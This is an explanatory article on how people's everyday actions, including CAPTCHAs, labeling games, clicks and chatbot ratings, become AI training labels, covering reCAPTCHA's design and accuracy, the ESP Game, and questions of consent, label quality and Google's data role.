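# Unwitting Human Labor in AI Training Data: Label Quality, Consent and Payment

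## What unwitting labor is and how an everyday act becomes a label

Unwitting labor is work that helps train AI systems, done by people who believe they are only opening an account, playing a game, looking something up or chatting. A company or research group records what they type or choose and uses the record to train software.

A person opening an email account in 2008 might have been asked to type two distorted words, "morning" and "overlooks". This was a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out programs built to register fake accounts in bulk. The user wanted an account, the email provider wanted to be sure the user was human, and neither cared about the word "morning". It came from a scan of an old printed page, and text-recognition software had failed to read it. The system that ran the test, reCAPTCHA, already had the answer for "overlooks". Typing that word correctly suggested that the user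 was a human who was reading properly, so the system kept that person's version of "morning" as a plausible guess. The example comes from *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008).

The user's answer paired a picture of a smudged word with its text. Von Ahn's team wanted such pairs to digitize old books and newspapers, and a programmer needs the same pairs to teach software to read bad print. The sociologist Casilli (2024) writes in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* that reCAPTCHA answers later improved text recognition, image search and self-driving cars, though he cites no source for this in that passage.

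### Labels, and how a model learns from them

A label is the answer that goes with an example. In the email user's case, the example is the picture and the label is "morning". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates the term with a spam filter, where each example is an email and its label is "spam" or "not spam".

A model is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose the filter gives an email a 72% chance of being spam. A formula called the loss measures how far that prediction is from the label. With the usual formula for yes-or-no questions, the loss is about 0.33 if the label is "spam" and about 1.27 if it is "not spam". Training shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a great many examples. Afterwards the filter can sort emails that nobody has labeled.

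Training loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the label, which in this case is whatever a user clicked. If a tired customer marks a genuine email from the bank as spam, training pushes the filter toward classifying that email as spam.

Some labels come from explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgment such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer or a vote between two answers. Others come from implicit feedback, which a company infers from behavior such as a click on the third search result, an edit to a suggested sentence, or a question retyped in different words. Google's glossary calls data that stands in for a missing answer a proxy label, and warns that such labels are often imperfect. Its example is a developer who has no record of rain and counts photographs of people with umbrellas instead, though in some places people carry umbrellas against the sun. Clicks are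 imperfect in the same way, because people click for many reasons besides having found what they needed.

Someone who gives explicit feedback by pressing thumbs-up means to judge the answer, but may not know that the judgment is used for training.

### Preferences, reward models and RLHF

Unlike the question of whether an email is spam, a request for a consoling letter to a friend has no single correct answer for a model to copy. People can still pick the better of two letters. Records of such choices are called preference data, and the training method that brought ChatGPT its success, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model,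 to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives every answer a number, and only the gap between two numbers matters. The standard version rests on a 1952 ranking model by Bradley and Terry, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the formula. For a given request, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

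P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. When a person picks the answer with the lower score, training raises that score and lowers the other.

The formula includes which answer won but not why. A user who read both letters closely leaves the same kind of record as one who tapped the shorter letter to clear the screen.

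*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes large, high-quality collections of preference data as expensive and slow to build, and the paper on Bayesian preference inference treats data collection as a critical bottleneck for the whole method. This partly explains the appeal of gathering the data from users. People read a chatbot's answers all day, and adding a rating button costs the company almost nothing.

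RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that rewards the model for answers a computer can verify, while preference training mostly shapes style and tastes that are hard to put into numbers. On this view, users' approval matters most for the qualities that software cannot check.

### Human computation

The idea that effort people spend anyway could do useful work can be traced fairly clearly to "Human Computation", the 2005 doctoral thesis of Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He defined the term as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". A human computation system gives people small tasks that computers do badly and combines the answers. *Human Computation*, a survey of the field by Quinn and Bederson (2011), traces the modern use of the phrase to von Ahn's thesis and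 the work leading up to it.

Von Ahn often argued that people's time was being wasted. In the abstract of a talk, also titled *Human Computation*, he estimated that the Empire State Building took 7 million hours of human work and the Panama Canal 20 million, while people spend billions of hours a year on computer solitaire. Carnegie Mellon University quoted him making a similar calculation for CAPTCHAs. People solved 60 million or more a day, at about ten seconds each, which came to over 150,000 hours a day. In both cases, he proposed building a useful task into what people were already doing. In the talk abstract, he openly asks whether people could play games and do work "without even realizing it", and whether billions of them might generate training data for computers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, other researchers were more excited by the prospect of teaching computers to do the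 tasks than by getting the tasks done.

Gomes (2007), a Wall Street Journal columnist, raised an early objection half in jest. Gomes opened a piece on von Ahn's games by accusing elite scientists of tricking web users into "toiling without pay" for some of the world's richest companies, but immediately conceded that nothing nefarious was going on.

Quinn and Bederson set two conditions for human computation. The problem must be one that computers might someday solve, and the system, rather than the participant, must direct the work. CAPTCHAs and labeling games meet both conditions. Clicks and chatbot ratings fit them less well, because the user decides what to search for or ask, and the company infers a judgment from what the user does next. In 2011 Quinn and Bederson noted that examples like reCAPTCHA were scarce, because matching a task to something people already do is very hard. Companies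 that train on clicks and chats don't need to insert a task, because people produce the data by using the product.

### What people do not know, and what they cannot refuse

"Without even realizing it" describes only some of the people whose actions become labels.

Some people do not know that they are doing any work. Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted* (2008) told readers that they might have helped transcribe old books by buying tickets on Ticketmaster. The science journalist Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, judged that most of the millions of people who solved reCAPTCHA puzzles every day were "completely unaware" of helping. He offered no survey, and some people certainly knew. Von Ahn and colleagues point to many blog posts praising reCAPTCHA, and suggest that some users accepted it more readily because it helped transcribe books.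 Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, use the word legibility to mean whether people know that a system is capturing their work. They note that legibility varies from person to person, so two people can use the same system and produce the same output while only one of them knows.

Other people know that a company collects their data but not what it will be used for. *Human-Data Interaction* (2014) treats awareness of collection as fairly easy to create, for example through notices about browser cookies, and awareness of what the data implies as harder. Li and colleagues call knowledge of the eventual use end-use awareness. Their examples include Wikipedia editors and journalists, who know that online platforms keep what they write but may not know that it improves a search engine or trains a language model. New uses can also appear after people share their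 data. A musician who put songs online before music-generating models existed may have understood every use there was at the time.

Some people know all of this and still cannot say no. Someone who has read about reCAPTCHA and objects to it has to type both words anyway or go without the email account. Li and colleagues use "power-to" for people's freedom to make decisions about their own data, such as staying out or deleting it, and warn that knowledge does not always bring that freedom.

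A clear notice can inform people who don't know that their data is being collected or how it will be used. It doesn't help someone who objects to a CAPTCHA, because that person needs a way to refuse it without losing access to the service.

The objector is not an unwitting contributor either, that is, a person whose action becomes training data without their knowledge. They may well be an unmotivated contributor, a person with no reason to care whether the label is right, whether or not they know that it is used. Contributors are often both, but unwitting contribution raises worries about consent, while unmotivated contribution raises worries about label quality.

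### Paid annotation and scraped text

*An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes paid annotators around the world who categorize, label, test and moderate text, images, audio and video under conditions it calls exploitative. They do not always know more than the person typing "morning". An essay from the Social Science Research Council reports on data workers who learn nothing about the systems that will train on their data. Refusing can also be hard for them, and Li and colleagues cite crowdworkers who complete requests that look suspicious or invasive because they need the income. Knowledge of how the data will be used and freedom to refuse therefore don't distinguish paid annotators from unwitting contributors very well. The difference is that paid annotators recognize the task as work and receive a wage for it, however small.

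Scraped text, such as the articles, forum posts and code that companies copy from the web in bulk, comes with labels in a technical sense, since a language model learns by predicting the next word and the author has already written it. But no system asked the author for that word. Quinn and Bederson reason the same way about PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. People made those links of their own accord, some perhaps before the algorithm existed, so Google had not prompted the work. Li and colleagues use a much broader category, "data labor", which covers any activity that produces "digital records useful for capital generation", including writing articles that later train a language model. Casilli's term for unnoticed work on platforms, "inconspicuous production", is at least as broad.

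The wide definition suits an argument about who profits. The narrow one is more useful for judging labels, because CAPTCHA and chatbot users respond to something a designer put on the screen, and the design affects their response, whereas an essayist writes for readers.

### Four questions for each channel

In a talk abstract, von Ahn compares human brains to processors in a distributed system, except that people need an incentive to take part. For any channel, it helps to ask first what the person wants, then what the system records, how it checks the answer, and what the person gets in return.

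Systems check labels in two main ways. The first is a control item, such as "overlooks," a question whose answer the system already has. The system uses a person's response to it to decide whether to trust their other answers. The second is an agreement check, which accepts a label only when independent people give the same one. The ESP Game, an image-labeling game from von Ahn's group, uses this check with two players who cannot communicate.

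| Channel | What the person wants | What the system records | How it checks the answer | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | To reach an account or a ticket | Typed words or selected images | Control items and agreement | Access |
| Labeling game | Fun and points | Words that describe a picture | Agreement between players | Entertainment |
| Search, shopping, text suggestions | A page, a product, a finished sentence | Clicks, purchases, accepted suggestions | No single right answer; patterns across many users | The service |
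| Chatbot | A useful answer | Conversations, ratings, choices between answers | Often no right answer to compare with | The answer |

A control item tests people on a question whose answer is already known, such as the spelling of "overlooks". An agreement check compares different people's answers, and it works for a photograph of a dog because two strangers will both tend to type "dog". When someone chooses the better of two consoling letters, there is no correct or expected answer to check the choice against, so a company that trains on it has to accept it largely unchecked.

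## reCAPTCHA: from transcribed words to labeled images

Von Ahn's group launched reCAPTCHA in 2007, and by July 2008 more than 40,000 websites used it. Google bought it in 2009 and later replaced the words with photographs. Von Ahn's group published how the word puzzles worked and how accurate the answers were. Google has published far less about the photographs, and people still dispute how it uses them.

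### How a word got its spelling

Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs read each scanned page. The system lined up their outputs and marked a word as "suspicious" if the programs read it differently or if it was not in an English dictionary. Von Ahn and colleagues found that at least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both programs had correctly read 99.74% of the others. About a quarter of the words in their books were suspicious, and the system sent only those to people to transcribe.

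The system showed each suspicious word beside a control word, such as "overlooks" in the earlier example, with both words distorted and in random order. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, their reading of the other word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted.

Suppose that a faded "morning" comes out of one program as "moming" and out of the other as "mornmg", and that the second visitor makes a slip:

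| Reader | Reading | Votes for "morning" | Votes for its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | moming | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second program | mornmg | 0 | 0.5 |
| First visitor | morning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second visitor | mourning | 1 | 1 |
| Third visitor | morning | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth visitor | morning | 3 | 1 |

The fourth visitor's answer decides the spelling. If one program had read the word correctly, "morning" would have started with half a vote and won with the third visitor's answer.

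These weights keep the software from outvoting people. The two programs have one vote between them, so if both give the same reading of a surname that isn't in the dictionary, one visitor's agreement brings the total only to 2, which is not enough. Every word therefore needs at least two visitors, and two are enough only when at least one program gave the same reading. Von Ahn and colleagues reported that the exact weights made little difference as long as a person's answer counted for more than a program's.

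They also reported that 67.87% of the words needed only two human answers. Under the voting rule, a program had already produced the winning spelling of these words, and visitors confirmed it. Another 17.86% of the words took three answers, 7.10% took four, 3.11% took five and 4.06% took six or more. The last group includes words that the system discarded as unreadable because six visitors asked for a different pair before any spelling had won. The average is about 2.6 answers per word, which fits the first year's totals of 1.2 billion solved puzzles and 440 million deciphered words.

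### How a settled word became a control word

Once a word's spelling was settled, it went into the digitized book, but the word became a control word only if the first three visitors typed the same thing and their answer differed from both programs' readings. The "morning" in the table does not qualify because the second visitor typed "mourning".

To tell people from software, reCAPTCHA used control words that people could read easily and software could not. By 2008 it had more than 100,000 of them. It showed rare words such as "abridged" as often as common ones such as "today", so a program typing words at random would pass about once in 100,000 tries.

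Visitors' transcriptions therefore became the test for later visitors. A wrong spelling that became a control word would put a mistake in a book and cause the test to reject people who read the word correctly.

### How accurate the answers were

Von Ahn's team tested the system on 50 New York Times articles from 1860, 1865, 1908, 1935 and 1970, a total of 24,080 words. Two professionals transcribed the same articles for comparison. A word counted as wrong if any letter in it was wrong. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors (99.1% accuracy), while a standard OCR program alone made 3,976 (83.5%). The professionals' transcription contained 189 errors before the team corrected it, so reCAPTCHA was nearly as accurate as paid typists.

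The 99.1% figure covers the whole process, in which software read most of the words. If visitors saw a quarter of the test words, as in the team's books, they saw about 6,020. Even if all 216 errors were among those words, the human error rate was no more than about 3.6%.

The real share was probably lower, because the programs misread about 0.26% of the words that never reached a visitor. Those misreadings would account for some 47 of the 216 errors and bring the rate down to about 2.8%. The most common errors came from OCR software that divided a page into words badly or missed words, and visitors couldn't correct those errors. But the estimate that a quarter of words were suspicious comes from books. If only a fifth of the newspaper words were suspicious, the ceiling would be about 4.5%. The team also corrected some predictable human mistakes before it counted errors, so the result doesn't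 reflect visitors' work alone.

It is also a rate for words that several people had voted on. The closest available measure of a single visitor's accuracy is the success rate on control words, which was 96.1% over more than a billion responses. That rate probably overstates how well one person reads a new smudged word, because a word became a control word only after three people had read it identically.

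Success rates ranged from 97.1% to 97.4% in English-speaking countries and from 92.6% to 96.9% in countries with other native languages. People who failed and tried again within 30 seconds succeeded only 89.9% of the time. Success rose with word length, from 93.7% on four-letter control words to 96.7% on seven-letter ones, which von Ahn and colleagues attributed to the extra context in longer words.

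The team claimed that reCAPTCHA took no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA, and on average people spent 13.06 seconds on it, compared with 13.51 seconds on a test of seven random characters. However, a footnote shows that visitors from countries where English was not the native language took 16.32 seconds on reCAPTCHA and 13.91 on the ordinary test. The team gave no significance test for that gap, but it suggests that some people spent about two extra seconds per puzzle transcribing a language they read less well.

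By 2008, website visitors were deciphering more than 4 million words a day through reCAPTCHA. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that conventional transcription at that pace would need over 1,500 people typing 40 hours a week. That figure assumes typists copy every word of every book twice, including the three-quarters that software reads well. If they typed only the words the software flagged as suspicious, about 390 people would be enough.

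### Attempts to feed in false answers

Because the answers to control words came from visitors, von Ahn's team considered whether someone could submit false answers in bulk, and judged the attack infeasible. A false answer would have to be submitted three times, each time with a different, correctly typed control word. An attacker guessing the control words at random would succeed once in 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, tries.

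That calculation covers only programs that cannot read the control word. A person can type that word correctly and enter nonsense for the other, as a group of people planned to do in April 2009.

Users of the message board 4chan who called themselves Anonymous were rigging Time magazine's online poll for the world's most influential person with programs that voted thousands of times a minute. Two weeks before the poll ended, Time added reCAPTCHA and the programs stopped working. The most detailed account is Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), a blog post that its writer updated with replies from reCAPTCHA's makers. The group first tried to read the puzzles with software and failed. It then planned to type the easier word correctly and the same rude word for every harder one, until the system accepted the rude word as the answer and the voting programs could use it.

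Von Ahn replied that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million puzzles a week and that the group had submitted only about 200,000. He wrote that they would have needed at least 100 times as many to have any effect. Ben Maurer, the chief engineer, added that each word went to several people and that filters caught those who always typed offensive answers. A commenter objected that repeatedly typing "cabbage" would work as well as a rude word. Maurer answered that the offensive-word filter was only one of several, and that a false result was essentially impossible even without it.

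A rough calculation supports von Ahn. If all 200,000 answers had been false and had arrived in one week, they would have made up one in 2,000 of that week's 400 million puzzles. The system assigned words to visitors at random, so the chance that pranksters gave all of the first three answers for a given word was about one in 8 billion. At 2.6 answers per word, 400 million puzzles were enough to settle roughly 150 million words, so the expected number of words spoiled this way that week is about 0.02.

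In an attack 100 times larger, pranksters would answer one puzzle in 20. Unless the filters stopped them, they would then give all of the first three answers for around 19,000 words a week. Each of those words would also qualify as a control word, because three visitors had agreed on a reading that neither program had produced. Honest visitors protected the system by heavily outnumbering the pranksters, and a CAPTCHA service with far fewer users could not have relied on that.

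Anonymous gave up on the flood and voted by hand. To go faster, its members wrote a guide to telling which of the two words was the control word and typed only that one, which doubled their speed, according to Music Machinery. Their candidate, 4chan founder moot, won the poll, as Milian (2009) reported for the Los Angeles Times in *Time poll crowns 4chan founder moot ‘most influential person’*.

This shortcut is a bigger problem for label quality than the flood was, because people can take it without meaning any harm. A correct answer to the control word is evidence that a person's other answer is good only if the person can't tell which word is the control. An impatient ticket buyer who learned to spot the control word could type anything for the other. Maurer wrote that people were only "so-so" at spotting it, particularly those paid to type CAPTCHAs. When someone did succeed, the vote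 would usually discard their answer, since careless strangers rarely type the same wrong thing.

### House numbers, and a network that could read them

In 2012 Google began showing visitors photographs of house numbers from its Street View images. A company spokesperson told InfoWorld, in a report carried by MacSurfer, that this was an experiment with street addresses only. The spokesperson denied that Google wanted visitors to fill gaps in Street View's data or to confirm what its maps already showed.

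Google soon had a neural network that could read house numbers on its own. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a model with eleven hidden layers directly on the photographs. Earlier systems had found the number, cut it into digits and recognized each digit in separate steps. The new one turned the whole image into a list of numerical features and passed these to several small classifiers. One estimated how many digits there were, and the others estimated what each digit was. For an image X, the probability of a particular number S with n digits is

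P(S | X) = P(length = n | X) × P(first digit | X) × … × P(last digit | X).

The paper's worked example is a photograph of the number 175 beside a door whose edge looks a little like a fourth digit. If the network gives a 90% chance to a length of three and a 90% chance to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5, the reading 175 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If it also gives a 9% chance to a length of four and a 20% chance to the door edge being a 1, the reading 1751 scores 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 1.3%, so the network outputs 175. The training labels were numbers that people had recorded for the images.

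On a public collection of about 200,000 house numbers, the network got the entire number right 96.03% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues considered that too low for a map, because a wrong number sends people to the wrong building, so they had the network discard low-confidence readings. It kept about 95.6% of the images and read 98% of those correctly, matching the accuracy of human operators. By then it had extracted close to 100 million street numbers worldwide.

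The same team then trained a similar network on millions of images of reCAPTCHA's distorted words. Tested on 100,000 examples from the hardest category, it read 99.8% of them correctly. In 2008, human visitors had read 96.1% of control words correctly. The puzzles were different, but a test meant to admit people and stop programs cannot work for long when programs read this accurately.

Von Ahn and colleagues had half expected programs to break reCAPTCHA in 2008. About 4% of the words in their scanned books were control words, which existing OCR programs could not read. A program that solved half of the puzzles could therefore raise OCR accuracy on those books by about two percentage points. The 2013 result applies less directly to digitizing books, because the distortions in its puzzles were artificial, not caused by faded ink.

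Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that operators had entered the street numbers by hand, and they thanked an operations team in India for the labeling. Their paper doesn't support popular accounts, which often credit the house-number network to people solving CAPTCHAs. They did not state where the answers for the reCAPTCHA images came from. They documented a transfer from Street View to reCAPTCHA, and New Atlas also reported that Google tried its technique for reading house numbers on its own puzzles. Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, wrote in 2014 that a new system for locating addresses used technology from both teams (quoted in BetaNews' *Google scanning and analyzing the numbers on your house*, 2014), but this doesn't show that visitors' answers trained that technology.

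### Checking a grid of photographs

In December 2014 Shet concluded that distorted text alone was "no longer a dependable test" (SiliconANGLE, 2014). Google (2014) introduced a checkbox marked "I'm not a robot" and software that estimated from other evidence whether the visitor was human. Most people only had to tick the box. If the software could not tell, it showed a puzzle, and one new kind asked the visitor to select every picture that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys. Google described this puzzle as based on image labeling, a classic problem in computer vision. Von Ahn's team had suggested in 2008 that a similar method might label large numbers of images.

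Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith*, a critical essay by the blogger Nick Heer, notes that Google doesn't disclose exactly how reCAPTCHA works, so nobody outside the company can be sure how it marks a grid. But the two-word design shows how a grid with some uncertain tiles could work. Suppose a visitor is asked to select all the traffic lights among nine photographs. The system has confirmed answers for seven of them, but software can't label the other two with confidence. The visitor passes by getting the seven right, and the system counts their choices on the other two as votes. Once enough visitors agree, it can treat those tiles as known and use them to test other people. The software's own guess could count as a fraction of a vote, as the OCR programs' readings did.

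But each tile whose answer is unknown makes the test weaker. Someone clicking at random has one chance in 512 of getting nine known tiles right, and one in 128 if only seven are known. Von Ahn and colleagues cited a convention that a program should pass no more than once in 10,000 tries. Meeting that standard takes at least 14 known tiles, so a nine-tile grid falls short even if every answer is known. A grid is therefore useful mainly alongside other evidence about the visitor, which is how Google described it in 2014.

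People also agree less easily on how to label image tiles than on how to transcribe words. "Morning" has one correct spelling, but if a tile shows only the pole of a traffic light, careful people will disagree about whether it counts. A majority vote on such a tile records how most people interpret the instruction, and a model trained on the result learns that interpretation.

A grid does not have to contain uncertain tiles. If staff or software had labeled all nine in advance, the grid would test visitors without collecting new labels. A visitor would see no difference between this grid and one that collects labels.

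### What Google does with the answers

Google used to be open about using the answers. On its reCAPTCHA site, as people quoted it in 2016, the company described turning visitors' time into "digitizing text, annotating images, and building machine learning datasets", which it said helped to preserve books, improve maps and solve hard AI problems. This is the best evidence that image answers served as training labels, because it comes from the company and states the purpose. It doesn't identify any dataset, or any model trained on one.

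Google later described narrower uses of the answers. In May 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that they trained self-driving cars and said they were used only to improve Google Maps. That October, two reCAPTCHA managers, Khormaee and Malenfant (2021), called the paid version "a pure security product" in *reCAPTCHA Enterprise puts users first*. They wrote that Google used the information it collected only to provide and improve reCAPTCHA and for general security.

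The two statements from 2021 conflict if they are about the same thing, because improving maps is not a security purpose. But they may be about different things. Khormaee and Malenfant were describing reCAPTCHA Enterprise, and "information collected" could mean data about the visitor's device and behavior, not the tiles the visitor chose. They also stressed that the Enterprise version tracks how people behave on a page and doesn't ask them to find crosswalks. If so, most visits would produce no image label. None of these statements includes a date when the labeling stopped.

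Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, called reCAPTCHA's second version "free image-labeling labor" and made the widely quoted estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on these tests. According to TechRadar's *A tracking cookie farm for profit*, they reasoned that because bots can solve the image tests, the service makes little sense as security and its real purpose must be to collect labeled images and tracking data.

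That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Google could sincerely offer a security product that works poorly, and website owners may want a test that stops the cheapest bots. If programs can already label these photographs perfectly, as TechRadar reported in its summary of the study, then human labels for them are worth less to Google. Labels for unusual or disputed photographs might still have value, but the study doesn't show that Google collects them. Heer, who finds several of the study's estimates poorly supported, says there is currently no evidence of the misuse alleged in a popular video based on the study. He also notes that outsiders have to rely on Google's own account, and that a leak about its search rankings contradicted earlier public statements.

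The claim that reCAPTCHA answers train self-driving cars is the most popular and has the least support. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* told readers that they played a very small part in piloting a driverless car when they picked out street signs. Casilli's version, mentioned earlier, also had no source. In an illustrated magazine feature, Healy called it "confirmed" that the answers teach the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. But when the reporters called Waymo, the company declined to confirm this and said only that it had many ways of labeling data.

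The engineers Healy quotes were guessing. One, at a car manufacturer, thought the idea made sense because Google had used people to check its text recognition before. Michael Cutter, a computer vision specialist at an agricultural technology company, couldn't imagine Google wasting so much human effort and suspected that it used the answers to double-check its classifiers. Another suggested that Google's algorithms generated their own training data and had little need for human confirmation. The car news site MotorBiscuit also finds the link plausible but acknowledges that Google has never confirmed it.

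A simpler explanation for the many buses, crosswalks and motorcycles in reCAPTCHA is that the images come from Street View, as TechRadar describes, and cameras that photograph streets record traffic. These pictures are usually the starting point for the argument that Google used the answers to train self-driving cars. Google may have used some answers this way at some point, and its 2016 wording about hard AI problems is broad enough to allow it. But no source here shows that it did, and the company has denied it.

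### Google's change of legal role in April 2026

On April 2, 2026, Google became a data processor for reCAPTCHA, leaving the websites that install the service as the only data controllers. Under European data law, a controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google had previously maintained that it was an independent controller.

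In a January post on Google's customer forum, *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, Sheik (2026) announced that Google's privacy policy and terms of use would no longer apply to visitors to reCAPTCHA-protected sites, and that the reCAPTCHA badge would no longer link to them. Google would use the data reCAPTCHA collects only to provide and maintain the service and to keep its security effective against new threats. This still seems to allow Google to use visitors' behavior to improve its bot detection.

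Several website owners doubted that they had gained any control. One asked how a customer could give Google instructions under a contract that Google writes and the customer can only accept. Another argued that Google was passing legal responsibility to its customers while keeping control of the design and the terms. A European data protection officer was more positive, because under the old arrangement websites had forced their visitors into an agreement with a third party. But the officer still worried that small organizations would have to read and monitor Google's long, complex cloud contracts.

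The German law firm Scheja & Partners sees the change mostly as a correction. Google's general cloud contracts had listed Google as a processor for reCAPTCHA since September 2022, while the terms specific to reCAPTCHA implied that Google was a controller. Google Cloud likewise says the limit on purposes was already in the terms. The new role matters more for the future, because a processor cannot decide on its own to use its customers' personal data for other purposes.

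It is unclear whether any of this covers a click on a picture of a bus. Google's data processing agreement, as Scheja & Partners quote it, concerns "data relating to individuals". A visitor's IP address and mouse movements clearly fit that description, but a record that most people saw a bus in a certain tile, with nothing to identify those people, arguably does not. Neither Sheik's announcement nor Google Cloud's explanation mentions image labels or addresses answers that Google collected before April. Scheja & Partners add that Google still doesn't specify which personal data reCAPTCHA processes or when it deletes that data, so website owners, who are now legally responsible for it, cannot tell their visitors.

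## Games that collect labels

In August 2003, four years before reCAPTCHA, Luis von Ahn's group put the ESP Game online to collect image labels from people who had come to play. Pairs of strangers looked at the same picture and tried to type the same word. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish wanted people to label the web's pictures "without realizing they were doing so".

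Playing a game is voluntary, unlike solving a CAPTCHA to buy a ticket, so the designers needed a game that people would choose to play and that still produced correct labels.

### Two strangers and one picture

The server paired players at random and gave each pair 2.5 minutes to get through 15 pictures. Partners could not talk or see each other's typing. They finished a picture when both had typed the same word, even if at different times. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the second types "handbag" and then "purse". Both players score, the next picture appears, and the server stores "purse" as a label. A pair could skip a hard picture only if both players pressed the pass button.

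The rules told players to "think like each other" and did not ask them to describe the picture. But two strangers who can't communicate have only the picture in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something it shows. Even a player who only wants points has a reason to type an accurate word.

Once a pair had agreed on "purse", the word became taboo for that picture. Later pairs saw the word on screen and could not type it, its plural or any phrase containing it. The game displayed up to six taboo words per picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the first matches to be general words such as "man" or "picture", and they banned agreed words to push later pairs toward more specific ones. The bans also gave each picture several different labels. When pair after pair passed on a picture, the server retired it for some months.

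The designers could also set a threshold for how many pairs had to agree on a word before it counted. The live game used a threshold of one.

### How the designers dealt with cheating

If a popular website persuaded players to type "a" for every picture, they would match every time and fill the database with nonsense.

Random pairing made it difficult for small groups to collude. The server also started games only every 30 seconds, so friends who logged in together would not automatically be paired. It refused to pair two players with the same internet address.

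Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed tracking the average time that pairs took to agree. A sharp drop would suggest that many players were cheating with the same trick. The server could then replace live partners with recordings of earlier games, so a cheater typing "a" against an honest recording would score nothing. The recordings also let someone play when nobody else was online. If the lone player matched the recorded pair's label, the label became more trustworthy, and a match on a different word produced a new label.

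They also suggested making each answer taboo for the rest of a pair's session and accepting a label only after more than one pair had agreed on it. Typing "a" would then work only once per session. Cheaters could still agree to type "one" for the first picture and "two" for the second, but "one" would be accepted as a label only if several cheating pairs happened to get the same first picture.

### Three tests of the labels

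In its first four months, the game collected 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures from 13,630 players. Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the labels in three ways.

They first picked ten labels at random, including "car", "dog", "smiling" and "Witherspoon", and looked at the pictures with those labels. Every picture matched its label. This test measures whether the labels are right, but not how many pictures of cars the game failed to label "car".

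Fifteen people who had not played during the trial then typed the six words they thought best described each of 20 pictures. For every picture, at least five of the game's six labels appeared in somebody's list, and the three words that people typed most often were all among the game's labels. The match on the three most common words is stronger evidence, because 15 people typing six words each produce 90 entries per picture, which makes it easier for a label to appear in at least one list.

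Finally, another 15 people looked at 20 pictures, each shown with six of the game's labels. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels (85%) to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 (1.7%) had nothing to do with the picture.

The pictures in the last two tests came from the first 1,023 to receive more than five labels. Pairs of players had agreed on a label for each of these at least six times, so the pictures were probably clearer than the average one on the web. The error rate may well be higher for murky thumbnails and crowded diagrams.

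### Google's version

Google licensed the ESP Game and launched it as Google Image Labeler in August 2006. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Image Labeler Addictive* (2006) reproduced the instructions, which gave pairs of players 90 seconds and asked for as many labels as possible "to describe each image you see". Google's players therefore knew they were labeling pictures, which the ESP Game's instructions had left out.

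Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* called Google's new name for the game dull and described von Ahn's approach as getting free labor from people who didn't realize they were providing it. One reader thought Google's real mistake was advertising the game's purpose, and predicted that people would now mislabel pictures just to spoil the result.

Players reported that within a month some of them were typing "congenita", "carcinoma" and "googley" whatever the picture showed. After each round players could see their partner's guesses, so the joke words spread and became an easy way to score, even though partners were paired at random and never talked. Google filtered out the words in early 2007. It is hard to know whether disclosure encouraged the prank, since the words were also funny and earned points.

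By July 2008, about 200,000 people had contributed more than 50 million labels to the ESP Game, or around 250 each. Its designers, von Ahn and Dabbish, had hoped for far more. They had calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could put one label on each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. After almost five years, the game had collected enough labels to do this for about one image in eight.

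Google closed Image Labeler along with several other products (Google, 2011). In 2016 it reused the name for a simpler task, in which people working alone check whether a label fits a picture. Google's help page says that their answers help verify labels on images used to train models for Photos and Image Search, and that Google shares some of the verified labels in Open Images, a public dataset. This explanation is much more specific than anything Google has published about reCAPTCHA's photographs.

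### Labels that a program could guess

Rewarding players for matching each other's labels favors accurate words, but it favors obvious ones even more. Suppose 70% of players shown an oak would type "tree" and 20% would type "oak". Two independent players would both type "tree" 49% of the time and both type "oak" 4% of the time. "Tree" would be 3.5 times as common as "oak" among the guesses but about 12 times as common among the matches. A player who recognizes the oak would have a better chance of matching by typing "tree".

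Taboo words stopped players from repeating a label but still let them enter closely related words. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined about 14,500 pictures from Google's version of the game. Of the 496 pictures labeled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and of the 85 labeled "clouds", 68% also had "sky". More than 10% of all the off-limits labels (Google's name for taboo words) were colors.

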